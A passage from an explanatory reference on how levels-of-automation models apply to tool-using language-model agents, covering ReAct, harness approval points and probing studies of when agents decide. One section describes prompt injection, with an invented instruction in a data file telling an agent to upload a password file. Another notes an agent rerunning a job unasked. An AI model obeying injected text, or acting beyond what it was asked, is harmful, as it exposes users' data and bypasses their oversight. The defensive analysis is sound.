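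Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich proposed a method called co-active design. As Kaber (2019) summarises it in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, designers define the automation by its interaction with people and analyse how the two depend on each other before deciding what to automate. Kaber also reports a similar worry from Naikar, who objected that a level of automation describes who does what at present but not who *could* do it, although people and machines often have overlapping abilities and can trade tasks as conditions change.

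Dependence between stages matters because automating one stage can add work at another without changing its level of automation. Suppose a controller tells a pilot by radio to stop climbing but doesn't enter the instruction in the computer. The conflict detector will keep predicting a climb that won't happen. Automating the analysis has therefore given the controller a new task at the action stage, which is entering instructions in the computer. The controller still gives instructions by hand, so the level at the action stage is unchanged and the detector passes the test of independent setting. A chart of levels would not show the added task.

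Rasmussen and Goodstein had described a harder case in 1987. Some plant emergencies develop too fast for people to handle, so the designer automates the safety response and leaves operators to keep production going within the limits the protection system sets. The two jobs are then clearly separate, and neither side needs the other's data. In most cases, however, the designer isn't fully confident in the automatic system and tells the operators to watch it and step in if it goes wrong. The operators then share a single decision with the designer, and to judge when to override the system, they need to know why the designer built it that way.

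Operators seldom got that information. Rasmussen and Goodstein reported that the reasons might survive only in the minutes of project meetings, because the person who knew them had moved to another job. They also cited studies showing that the information people need to follow a fixed procedure is typically not enough to detect and recover from errors. A protection system can therefore display every output and still not give the operator enough information to check it.

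Jamieson and Skraaning, who were more sceptical than Kaber, quoted a 2013 report by Abbott, McKenney and Railsback on airlines that had begun with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. With experience, several airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots select the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features independently and in many combinations, so the airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

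This is a good objection to a single scale, and it supports setting the level of automation separately for each stage. A pilot can fly by hand while following the flight director, a display of steering cues, or let the autopilot steer, so the machine can supply guidance with or without carrying it out. Other divisions of the flight-deck equipment don't follow the 2000 model's four stages. The autothrottle controls engine power and the autopilot controls the flight path, and each of them senses, computes and acts.

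Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated the reply that each stage could have its own scale. They worried that researchers would then describe each system as a unique case and could no longer offer designers general predictions. That would weaken the model as a science of human performance. But a designer who only wants to know whether advice can be switched off while warnings stay on doesn't need a general prediction.

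Wickens defended the stages on roughly these practical grounds. In Kaber's account, Wickens's contribution to the special issue accepts that the models need both simplifying and elaborating. Wickens's later talk reduces the four stages to two: situation assessment ("what's going on") and decision and action ("what do we do?"). A collision-avoidance aid can show a pilot all nearby traffic or only the most threatening aircraft. It can also offer a choice of manoeuvres or command a climb. A designer can combine either display with either kind of advice.

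The shorter version keeps the boundary that matters most for people's performance without requiring anyone to defend the other boundaries. Researchers still use it. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a maritime collision-avoidance aid, distinguishes aids that only diagnose the situation from aids that also advise what to do.

But even this boundary can fail to keep the stages separate. To show only the most threatening aircraft, a program has to rank a nearby one approaching slowly against a distant one approaching fast, and the pilot can't respond to traffic that the display leaves out. Rasmussen and Goodstein made the related point that messages to operators range from neutral facts through advice to direct orders, and that a message's form, as well as its content, can shift authority.

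### What kept the parts apart

Older systems fairly often let people set the level of automation at one stage without changing the others, because engineers had built many of the functions as separate devices. An airport could install a detector without a resolution aid, and a pilot could switch off the autopilot and keep using the flight director.

They met the requirement of an inspectable hand-over less consistently. When an air traffic controller reads a warning and then speaks to a pilot, the controller links analysis to action and has a chance to check the warning before anything happens. An automatic reactor shutdown has no such link because its designers left the person out to save time. Even where a person did stand between two devices, the display often lacked the facts or reasons needed for checking.

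Containment was probably the most dependable of the three. The ground proximity warning system described earlier can sound an alarm at the wrong moment, but it can't move the aircraft's controls, because its designers gave it no way to. To make such a device do more, someone had to build a new connection, which was slow and hard to do by accident. None of this depended on whether the four stages correctly described human thought.

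The separation was weaker where engineers had joined many devices together. Jamieson and Skraaning found it speculative to assign levels in process plants, where protections, controllers, scripts and programs work in combination. For highly automated nuclear plants, they asked whether operators should deal with many automated agents, each attached to a component or sub-system, or with a single agent that covers them all. With a single agent, the equipment could stay as separate as before, with its own limits on what each part can do, but the operator would see only what the agent passed on.

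## What happens to the stages when one model reasons and calls tools in a loop?

In older equipment, the stages were distinct mostly because engineers had built them as separate devices. In a language-model agent, one model writes everything from the search queries to the command that carries out a repair.

### Thoughts and actions from one policy

The pattern comes from ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), a way of prompting one language model to do both in the same run (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Earlier researchers mostly had models either reason in text without consulting anything outside the model or choose actions without writing out any reasoning.

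At step t, the agent has a context made up of its observations (o) and actions (a) so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible next action aₜ in the context cₜ. The actions ordinarily come from a set A of things the agent can do in its environment, such as searching Wikipedia. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is language, so writing any piece of text also counts as an action.

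When the policy picks something from L, the result is a *thought*. A thought changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation. It only extends the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

When the policy picks an action from A, the environment returns an observation, and the context gains both. A single policy produces thoughts and actions from the same context, so it also determines when to stop thinking and act, whereas the designer of a conflict aid for air traffic controllers sets this in advance.

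The definition separates text that stays in the context (L) from actions that reach outside it (A). Each category combines two of the four stages. L contains analysis and decision, since Yao and colleagues counted both picking out the important part of an observation and making a plan as thoughts. A contains acquisition and implementation. In their experiments, actions included looking up a Wikipedia page (acquisition) and, in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, picking up an object and putting it somewhere (implementation).

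The ReAct experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model, without further training. The prompt contained a few examples of similar tasks, with the thoughts and actions written out by a person. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require more than one Wikipedia passage, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. On Fever, a fact-checking test, it scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. The results were stronger on ALFWorld, where ReAct was given only one or two examples and its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained on thousands.

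In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) questioned where ReAct's gains came from. They tested four models on ALFWorld, varying the examples in the prompt. When they moved all the thoughts in an example to its beginning, three of the four models did better, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3%. When they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task, the same three models did about as well as before, or better. Performance fell sharply when the examples showed a different kind of chore from the one the model had to do.

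Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct depended on examples that closely resembled the task, not on the content of the thoughts. Claude Opus's results fit this conclusion poorly. It did best of the four models with the standard prompt, but its success rate fell from 56.6% to 50% when the thoughts came first, and to 30% with the stock phrase. Still, the experiment showed that a sensible thought before an action doesn't prove that the action depended on it.

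### Reasoning by training

That result is now mostly of historical interest, because developers no longer rely on a few examples to get a model to reason. OpenAI (2025) taught its o3 and o4-mini models how and when to use tools through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. In the models' system card, which covers their abilities and risks, OpenAI (2025) described them searching the web and running programs in the middle of their reasoning.

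Both models are now out of date, but the pattern has become standard. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, current Claude models can reason between tool calls as well as before the first one. On the usual setting, the model determines whether to reason and how deeply.

In ReAct's notation, such an agent still has one policy over A ∪ L, the combined space of actions and language, but that policy now comes from training instead of a handful of examples. Training that rewards only the final result doesn't favour text that keeps analysis and decision separate. A model can search before finishing its diagnosis, then revise the diagnosis and settle on a repair in the same paragraph.

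### A failed nightly job

In an invented example, a company runs a program every night that reads the day's sales from its shops and writes a report. One morning the report is missing, and an employee asks a coding agent to find out why and fix the problem.

| Step | What the agent does | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: reads last night's log | The job stopped at a date it couldn't read | Acquisition |
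| 2 | Reasoning: either one row is damaged or a shop has changed its date format | None | Analysis |
| 3 | Tool call: searches the sales file for dates in other formats | 412 rows, all from one shop, have the day before the month | Acquisition |
| 4 | Reasoning: the shop has changed its format, so the job will fail every night | None | Analysis |
| 5 | Reasoning: converting the dates is better than skipping the rows, which would leave out real sales | None | Decision |
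| 6 | Tool call: edits the program to convert the dates | The file is saved | Action |
| 7 | Tool call: runs the program's tests | All pass | Acquisition |
| 8 | Tool call: runs the nightly job again | A new report | Action |
| 9 | Tool call: reads the total in the new report | The total is in the normal range | Acquisition |
| 10 | Message: tells the employee what went wrong and what has changed | The loop ends | Action |

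The labels look reasonable, and steps 4 and 5 fall on either side of the boundary between analysis and decision. The shop's dates have changed format regardless of what anyone wants, but converting them is the better repair only if a complete report is worth the extra code.

But some labels are debatable. Running the tests in step 7 gathers information, but it also executes a program that could have side effects. The message in step 10 is an action by the agent, but for the employee it is information and analysis. The table also lists only one decision, although the agent made several. In step 8, for example, it reran the job without first asking whether anyone wanted that. If the job also emails the report to 50 managers, rerunning it may have been the agent's most consequential choice, and no reasoning text records it.

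### Token, step or whole task

The labels also depend on how finely one divides the work. *DUCTILE* (2026), which applies agents to engineering analysis, describes a smaller loop inside the agent loop. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until it produces a token that marks the end of its response. Every token comes from the same kind of computation, whether it belongs to a diagnosis or a command, so there are no separate stages to label at this scale.

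The model still makes choices, and some of them occur within steps listed as actions in the table. The edit in step 6 has to specify what the program does if it meets a date it still can't read, such as skipping the row or stopping the whole job. The model decides this while writing the code, in perhaps a dozen tokens, and the table doesn't list the decision separately.

At the other extreme, someone can treat the whole repair as one unit. The employee asked for a working report and got one, so the agent did all four stages at a high level of automation. This fairly describes what the employee handed over, but it would equally describe an agent that asked for approval before step 6 if the employee simply approved everything.

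The choice of unit can also mislead. Someone who counts labels would find four acquisition steps and one decision, and might describe the agent as mostly information automation, even though it rewrote a program and ran it. EASA's warning against splitting a system into small functions when classifying it applies too. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) takes the agent's whole trajectory as the unit of behaviour, because each output becomes the input to the next step and variation builds up.

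The tool call is probably the most useful unit for setting levels of automation, because it is the smallest piece of the agent's work that ordinary software can reliably stop.

### Every search involves a decision

Even with the tool call as the unit of analysis, acquisition overlaps with other stages. In step 3, the model chose to search, selected the sales file over other sources, and decided what to look for, and then the harness ran the search. A step that counts as acquisition in the repair as a whole is therefore also a small decision followed by an action.

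The test that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed for a decision was whether it depends on the value of the outcomes. Choosing a search passes that test. In decision theory, the value of a search is the difference between the best choice with its result and the best choice without it:

Σ P(d) × [max over a of Σ P(o | a, d) × V(o)] − [max over a of Σ P(o | a) × V(o)]

The outer sum runs over the possible results d of the search, and V is again the value of each outcome. The search is worth running if this difference is larger than its cost.

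Suppose that after step 2 the two explanations are equally likely. Converting the dates takes 10 units of work in either case. Skipping the unreadable rows loses nothing if only one row is damaged, but loses the equivalent of 100 units if a whole shop's sales go missing. Without the search, the best choice is to convert, for a loss of 10. With the search, the agent can skip the row in one case and convert in the other, for an average loss of 5, so the search is worth 5. If missing sales were a loss of only 10, the average would be 5 with or without the search, and the search would be worth nothing. The search loses its value because a complete report matters less in the second version, even though the probabilities are the same.

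A language model can choose a search without calculating any of this, but its choice still implies some view of what matters. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats deciding which data sources are more reliable as a subjective judgement, which an agent at the lowest level of autonomy should make only if the user asks. Richard and colleagues write that an agent's choice of sources "confers decision rights", because it determines what information a military commander can reason with.

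Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's wrong answers on HotpotQA by hand and attributed 23% of them to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering.

A radar's scan pattern, like an agent's choice of searches, reflects someone's view of what is worth looking at. But the radar's designers chose the pattern beforehand and had time to examine it, while an agent makes a new choice at each search. This difference hardly matters for most searches in a log file, but it matters more when the sources disagree or when the search itself affects the outside world.

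### Other people's mappings

The loop is older than language models. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) traces it to the sense–plan–act cycle of robotics, to a monitor–analyse–plan–execute cycle for self-managing computer systems, and to the observe–orient–decide–act (OODA) loop, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. "Orient" means using experience to interpret what one has observed, so Boyd's four steps correspond roughly to the four stages of automation.

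The monitor–analyse–plan–execute cycle was designed to let people develop the control machinery separately from the parts it managed. An agent follows the same cycle but may not have the same separation, and published mappings of agents differ in how much separation they assume.

Human-factors researchers Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) make the most direct use of the 2000 model in their commentary *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. They hold that generative AI automates all four stages at once. This assumes that the unit is the complete piece of work a user receives, and at that scale it is hard to dispute. They also rename the last stage "action specification", which suits agents well because the model specifies an action by writing a tool call and the harness implements it.

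A mapping can also skip the stages and give the whole tool one level. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), a study of how coding agents and people share work, puts programs that suggest code at levels 2 to 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and agents at level 5, 6 or higher. A single level would hide the difference if an employee in the nightly job let the agent read any file without asking but insisted on approving every edit.

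*Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) assumes that systems gain the phases of the OODA loop one at a time as they become more capable. In this scheme, a plain language model only acts. Adding memory lets it observe, adding goals lets it orient, and a full agent also decides. But the paper's example of the lowest level is a model that classifies or summarises emails, and in the four-stage model that is analysis with no action. The third level has no "decide" phase, although the paper describes its main ability as choosing actions for a purpose. The scheme ranks systems reasonably by complexity but is a poor guide to which stages a system automates.

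Richard and colleagues cite the four stages, then sort the properties of agents under four functions of their own: sensing, deciding, acting and learning. They list an agent's choice of sources under sensing, but also say it confers decision rights. Both descriptions are right, which is the same difficulty as with step 3. They assign another property, how random variation accumulates over many steps, to all four functions.

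Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume in *From State to Action* that an agent has no separate stages unless someone builds them. In their account, an ordinary agent reconstructs the state of the task, judges whether it is ready to act, chooses an action and fills in the details within a single stretch of generated text, and the pressure to produce the next call can make it overlook facts from earlier in the conversation. They trained small open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) to write a separate, structured result for each OODA step, and ordinary software checked each result before the next step.

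This raised the success rate by 4.5 to 7 percentage points over models trained to write the call directly. A version that wrote all four results in one pass achieved about four fifths of the gain at every model size, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the model write out the steps in a fixed form rather than from running them separately. The models were small and ran with their built-in reasoning mode off, so the gain may not carry over to the strongest current agents. Even with explicit steps, the stages don't fully match the original four, since "Orient" includes judging whether to call a tool or ask the user a question, which Parasuraman and colleagues would have counted as a decision.

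### What the harness can stop

The loop appears to keep decision and implementation separate, because the harness reads each tool call before running it, but to merge analysis and decision, because the model does both in the same text.

The first half is mostly right. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a user asking about the weather in Paris. The model's tool request has no effect outside the conversation until the developer's program runs it.

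A designer can therefore set the level of automation for implementation separately from the other stages. The harness can run the file search in step 3 automatically, hold the edit in step 6 until the employee approves it, and refuse to run the job again in step 8. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places approval checkpoints in the harness for this reason. The hand-over can also be inspected, because the call exists as text before it takes effect.

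This boundary is useful only to whoever controls the harness. When o3 searched the web while reasoning in ChatGPT, the boundary was inside OpenAI's software, which ran the search, and the user had no program of their own between the model and the search tool.

The size of the call matters too. If the agent in the example writes a 60-line script that checks each row, deletes some and sends the rest to a database, the harness runs the whole script as one call. Once the script starts, every choice the model wrote into it takes effect without another stop. A person can read the script first, but has to find those choices in the code.

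A harness can also check that a call has the right form without checking whether the call makes sense. Guo and colleagues point out that a well-formed call can rest on outdated information. The edit in step 6 would look just as valid if the 412 rows came from last year's file. Someone can therefore check a call at the boundary between decision and implementation, but how much protection this gives depends on what they check.

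### When data works as an instruction

The conflict aid passed the containment test because a false altitude could lead to bad advice but couldn't give the aid control of an aircraft. An agent is harder to contain because it reads text, which can include instructions.

Suppose someone at the shop has typed an instruction into the comments column of the sales file, saying that to repair the file, the reader must first upload the company's password file to a certain address. The agent reads it in step 3. A conventional program would store the instruction as data, but the model receives it in the same context as the employee's request and may write a tool call that obeys it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, a kind of attack the programmer Simon Willison identified in 2022.

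Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that the weakness is architectural. Ordinary secure systems keep data and commands on separate paths, but a language model processes both as a single sequence of tokens, with no mechanism for marking which ones are authorized commands. In their view, the obvious remedies don't fix this. An attacker can include the same special marks that a developer puts around untrusted text, or claim the higher rank if the developer ranks some instructions above others.

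The harness shortens a long history by summarising it, and Raghavan and Schneier warn that the summary can preserve an injected instruction. The agent could then obey the instruction many steps later, when the file it came from is no longer in the context.

Their article is an essay without experiments, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Training can help, and OpenAI reported strong results for o3 and o4-mini on an internal benchmark for instruction hierarchy, the ranking of some instructions above others. But containment requires that tampering *cannot* have this effect. Lowering the success rate isn't enough, because an attacker who can plant text in thousands of files needs only one success.

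The planted sentence doesn't add a tool to the harness's list, so in a narrow sense the agent's abilities haven't changed. If the agent can only read the sales file and write a message to the employee, the worst result is a false or misleading message. But coding agents usually have a command line, which lets them install programs, write new ones and contact other computers. A sentence in a data file can then lead the agent to do nearly anything the employee's account permits, including giving itself further abilities.

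The harness can contain an agent, but only as tightly as its permissions are set, and nothing inside the model provides containment. An agent with a command line starts with broad abilities that the designer has to restrict, whereas older devices started with narrow ones.

### Analysis and decision in one text

Analysis and decision are still distinct functions in the loop, so the second half of the claim, that the boundary between them disappears, is too strong. A person reading steps 4 and 5 can tell the diagnosis from the choice of a repair, and can accept one while rejecting the other. But the loop removes the stop between them. The model goes from "the shop has changed its format" to "convert the dates" with no software in between to hold the diagnosis until someone has seen it.

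Anthropic's settings don't let developers adjust analysis and decision separately. One setting controls reasoning, and another, called effort, controls how much work goes into the whole response. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, developers can't turn reasoning off. A series of tool calls also counts as a single model turn, and the reasoning setting can't change within a turn, so a developer can't allow reasoning for the diagnosis and then turn it off for the choice of a repair.

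With some older models, the developer can take over part of the decision by forcing the model to call a particular tool. Where this works on the usual setting, the response starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning. Taking over the choice of tool therefore also removes the written analysis. The test of independent setting is meant to detect this kind of dependence. The newest models reject all forced calls.

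A user can ask for a diagnosis and a list of options without a recommendation. If the harness also withholds the editing tools, the user chooses the repair. But the model still decides what to look for and when to stop looking, and its diagnosis may include advice even when the user asked for none.

The hand-over has become harder to inspect since 2022. ReAct's thoughts were ordinary text, and Yao and colleagues presented it as an advantage that a person could edit a thought to correct what the agent did next. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of its current models. Developers can get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, no readable reasoning. When they return a tool's result, they have to send the encrypted reasoning back unchanged. An employee who saw a wrong diagnosis in the summary could stop the agent or send it a correction, but couldn't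 edit the diagnosis before the model used it.

The amount of text also makes the agent harder to supervise. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what a supervisor would have to follow, including the agent's reasoning, its tools, the details of each call and its changing plans. They conclude that a simple question, such as why the agent chose a tool, can be practically impossible to answer.

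Sometimes there is no written analysis to inspect. In another example from Anthropic, a user asks for the revenue from selling 150 units at $50 and how it compares with the monthly average. With reasoning between tool calls, the model gets $7,500 from a calculator, writes that it should now query the database, and does so. Without it, the model reasons once at the start, uses the calculator, and then queries the database with no text in between. Both versions make the same calls and reach the same answer, 44% above average. In the second, no visible analysis comes just before the decision to query the database, though the model may still have done some in the computation that produced the call.

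## Does the model analyse before it decides?

The order of the sentences in a coding agent's reasoning doesn't show whether it analysed before it decided. An agent may write "the shop has changed its format" and then "convert the dates", but it could have made the choice before writing either sentence, just as people can write down reasons for a choice they have already made. If the reasoning text is the analysis stage, the choice should form while the model writes it or afterwards. If the choice exists before the first word, a person who reads the text to check the analysis may be checking something that had no influence on the choice.

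To find out when choices form, researchers have examined the numbers that a model computes while it reads and writes.

### Probes and steering

A language model passes text through a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*, often several thousand. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, but some patterns in them correlate with particular behaviour.

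A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts the behaviour from the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model will call a tool. The researcher gives the model many requests, records the activations at a fixed point, and notes whether the model went on to call a tool. A fitting procedure then finds a weight for each number. For a new request with activations x, the probe multiplies each number by its weight in w, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability:

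ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 1.5 gives about 0.82. The probe predicts a call if ŷ is at least 0.5.

Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random request that led to a call than to a random request that didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of .5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

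A high score shows that the activations contain information about the coming choice, but not that the information affects the choice. To test that, researchers use *activation steering*, which changes the activations while the model runs. They average the activations over requests that led to a call (μ₊) and over requests that didn't (μ₋), and take the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then add a multiple of this difference to the model's activations h at one layer:

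h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative α pushes it away. The push is stronger the further α is from zero. If many choices flip, the information along v has some influence on them.

### A choice before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods on two small open models that reason before they answer, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models have 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), respectively. They received requests from two benchmarks, along with descriptions of the available tools. Only some of the requests had a suitable tool.

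The probes read the activations just before the first reasoning token. AUROC was above .90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above .95 in three. Predictions got worse early in the reasoning and were nearly perfect again by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one at the end in more than 80% of cases.

At the strongest settings, steering towards a call flipped 21% to 79% of the choices, depending on the model and benchmark, and steering away flipped 11% to 58%. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

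In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model noted that it had no way to play audio and told the user so. With steering, it noted the same problem but concluded that setting the volume was the correct action, and set it to 100.

Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals and categorised the differences. Across both steered models and both benchmarks, they agreed on how to categorise 161 cases in which steering added a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered model had invented facts or user intentions, or had acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. Of the 88 agreed cases in which steering removed a call, only four involved such inventions, and in 61 the model mainly hesitated or wavered. This difference makes sense, because a model can hardly justify calling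 an unsuitable tool without making something up, but it can reject a suitable one by raising doubts.

These results show that the model's state before reasoning often favours one choice, and that the model can write a fluent case for a choice imposed on it. They don't show that reasoning usually plays no part. If a colleague has ordered coffee on each of the last 100 mornings, anyone can predict tomorrow's order, even if the colleague hasn't chosen yet. Similarly, "no call" is easy to predict when no available tool can satisfy the request. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a program given only the request could identify the right tool about as well as a readout of the model's activations. A high early AUROC may therefore partly reflect what the request is about.

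The steering results have a different weakness. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated v from the moment before reasoning, but they added it both while the model read the request and while it wrote, so it could have affected the reasoning. On one benchmark, steering added calls in 62% of cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned and in only 29% when it didn't, which suggests that some of the effect passed through the reasoning.

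How much a model can decide before it reasons probably depends on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering made a model change its answer to a question about sport and support the new answer with the false premise that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the paper also found that reasoning raised the larger model's score on logic puzzles from 65.4% to 89.6%, while barely changing its score on spotting anachronisms (87.4% to 87.8%). A model that needs to reason to solve a puzzle can't have had the solution beforehand, although it may have had a guess.

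### Belief and action in a grid world

Whether to call a tool is a yes-or-no choice that may need little analysis. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which beliefs and actions are easier to tell apart. An open model with 20 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. At each step, it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved one square left, right, up or down.

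The team used probes to estimate b(s), the probability that the model gave to each possible state s, meaning its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They then inferred a value g for each state from the model's own moves, on the assumption that it tends to move into states it values. The expected value of a move a is

U(a) = Σ b(s) × g(state that a leads to from s)

This is the decision formula from the start of this reference, with b in place of the probabilities and g in place of the values. *Regret* is the value that the actual move loses compared with the best move in each state, averaged over the beliefs. It is the sum of two parts:

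R = [max over a of U(a)] − U(move made)

I = Σ b(s) × [max over a of g(state that a leads to from s)] − [max over a of U(a)]

R is the *belief–action gap*, or how much the model loses by not choosing the best action given its own beliefs and values. I is the value of perfect information, or how much the model would gain by learning the exact state before choosing.

Suppose the model assigns equal probability to being on square A and square B. Going up is worth 10 from A and 0 from B, and going right is worth 4 from A and 8 from B. On average, up is worth 5 and right is worth 6, so right is the better move. A model told which square it was on would go up from A and right from B, for an average of 9. If the model goes up without being told, R is 6 − 5 = 1 and I is 9 − 6 = 3, for a total regret of 4.

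Okcu and colleagues calculated both parts for 3,194 decisions. For the "before" figures, they forced the model to move without reasoning.

| | Belief–action gap R | Value of information I | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.467 | 0.214 | 0.681 |
| After reasoning | 0.268 | 0.314 | 0.582 |

Total regret fell by only about 15% because two larger changes partly offset each other. R fell by 43%, so the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better. The I term rose by 47% because the estimated beliefs became vaguer. On states not seen in training, the probe identified the exact position in 34.8% of cases before the model reasoned and in 13.1% afterwards.

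Reasoning seems to have improved how the model chooses a move from its beliefs. If it had mainly improved the model's assessment of its situation, the beliefs should have become sharper, and they did not. Choosing a move can still include analysis in the four-stage sense, such as predicting where a route leads, and neither R nor I measures this separately.

The numbers also depend on rough estimates. The model could see the whole grid, so the vagueness may come from the probe rather than the model. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. Part of the 0.467 may come from a poor estimate of the model's values rather than from the model's failure to act on them.

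To see when the model settled on a move, the team interrupted its reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move each time. The average probability of its final move rose from .35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to .92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed an average of six times before it settled, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. Where the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

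In this task, the model usually made its choice during the reasoning, but a reader would have learned of it late. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lag across nine models and seven benchmarks. Its measure of internal commitment matched when the answer appeared in the text on only 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the model kept writing what looked like deliberation after its answer had settled.

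The grid-world model's changes of preferred move also rarely came from correcting a mistake about its situation. Okcu and colleagues asked it six questions about the current state at points around 682 such changes, and an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of them. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway.

Still, the text strongly influenced the model's choice. In 396 trials, the team took reasoning that the model had written for one decision and inserted it into a second. On average, the model then gave the move from the first decision a probability of .60 to .67, compared with .13 to .17 for the move it had originally made in the second. Adding a single sentence claiming that the second-favourite move was correct switched the model's preference every time when the eventual move had a probability below .7, and in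 62.5% of cases when that probability was .95 or above. A targeted steering direction, by contrast, produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction.

### When the text does the analysis

The clearest evidence that a model can analyse in its reasoning text comes from a task that requires it to keep track of changes. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), an agent had to move unlocked files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. A background job occasionally reversed the lock on one file. The agent saw which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so it had to work this out from the history.

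Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts. With reasoning, it did so in 1.4% to 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text the agent kept. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length didn't produce the same benefit. The content of the text clearly mattered here, unlike in most of the older ReAct tests. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history with one lock in a different state, the agent acted on the inserted text even though its own history contradicted it.

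An accurate table of all the locks didn't help as much as reasoning either. If the reasoning only supplied an analysis of the current state, the table should have worked as well. The agent apparently also needed the reasoning to turn that information into a safe action, so even here the reasoning wasn't purely an analysis stage.

Earlier notes could also cause errors. When an event locked a file that Qwen3-8B's notes described as unlocked, the agent without fresh reasoning moved the file in 31 of 75 cases. With fresh reasoning, it still did so in 21. An old diagnosis in an agent's history may likewise no longer be true when someone reads it.

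In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect of false text in models that control vehicles and robots from camera images. When they replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning but left the images unchanged, its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They then trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards, and these performed better than models that reasoned first. The training also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the order alone. But a designer can evidently choose whether the text comes before or after the action. If it comes after, it may sound like an analysis, but it can't have led to the action.

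### The decision or the next word?

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found almost the opposite of the tool-call experiments, in which the model chose early. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak, for example to correct a wrong fact, or stay silent. Before the model began reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of .664, hardly better than the .631 that a program achieved from the words of the conversation alone. The probe's AUROC stayed near that level for most of the reasoning and rose sharply at the end, to .976.

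In a version of the model trained to answer without reasoning, the decision was already readable at .997 once the model had read the conversation. The same underlying model can therefore settle on a choice immediately or during its reasoning, depending on how it is trained and run.

Another probe in this study comes closest to showing that the model analyses before it decides. It predicted which of five kinds of problem the conversation contained, such as a wrong fact or an undefined term. It was right 50.6% of the time before the model began reasoning. By the end of the reasoning it was right only 33.5% of the time, when probes trained on shuffled labels got about 29%. The model seems to have represented the kind of problem first and decided whether to speak later. But it had just read the conversation containing the problem, so the early signal may reflect comprehension more than a separate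 step of analysis.

The version that answered directly missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, while the original model with reasoning missed 57.9%. Their rates of needless interruption were fairly similar, at 27.6% and 23.2% respectively. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve the reasoning version's overall score. A designer who wants a written analysis to inspect may have to accept worse decisions.

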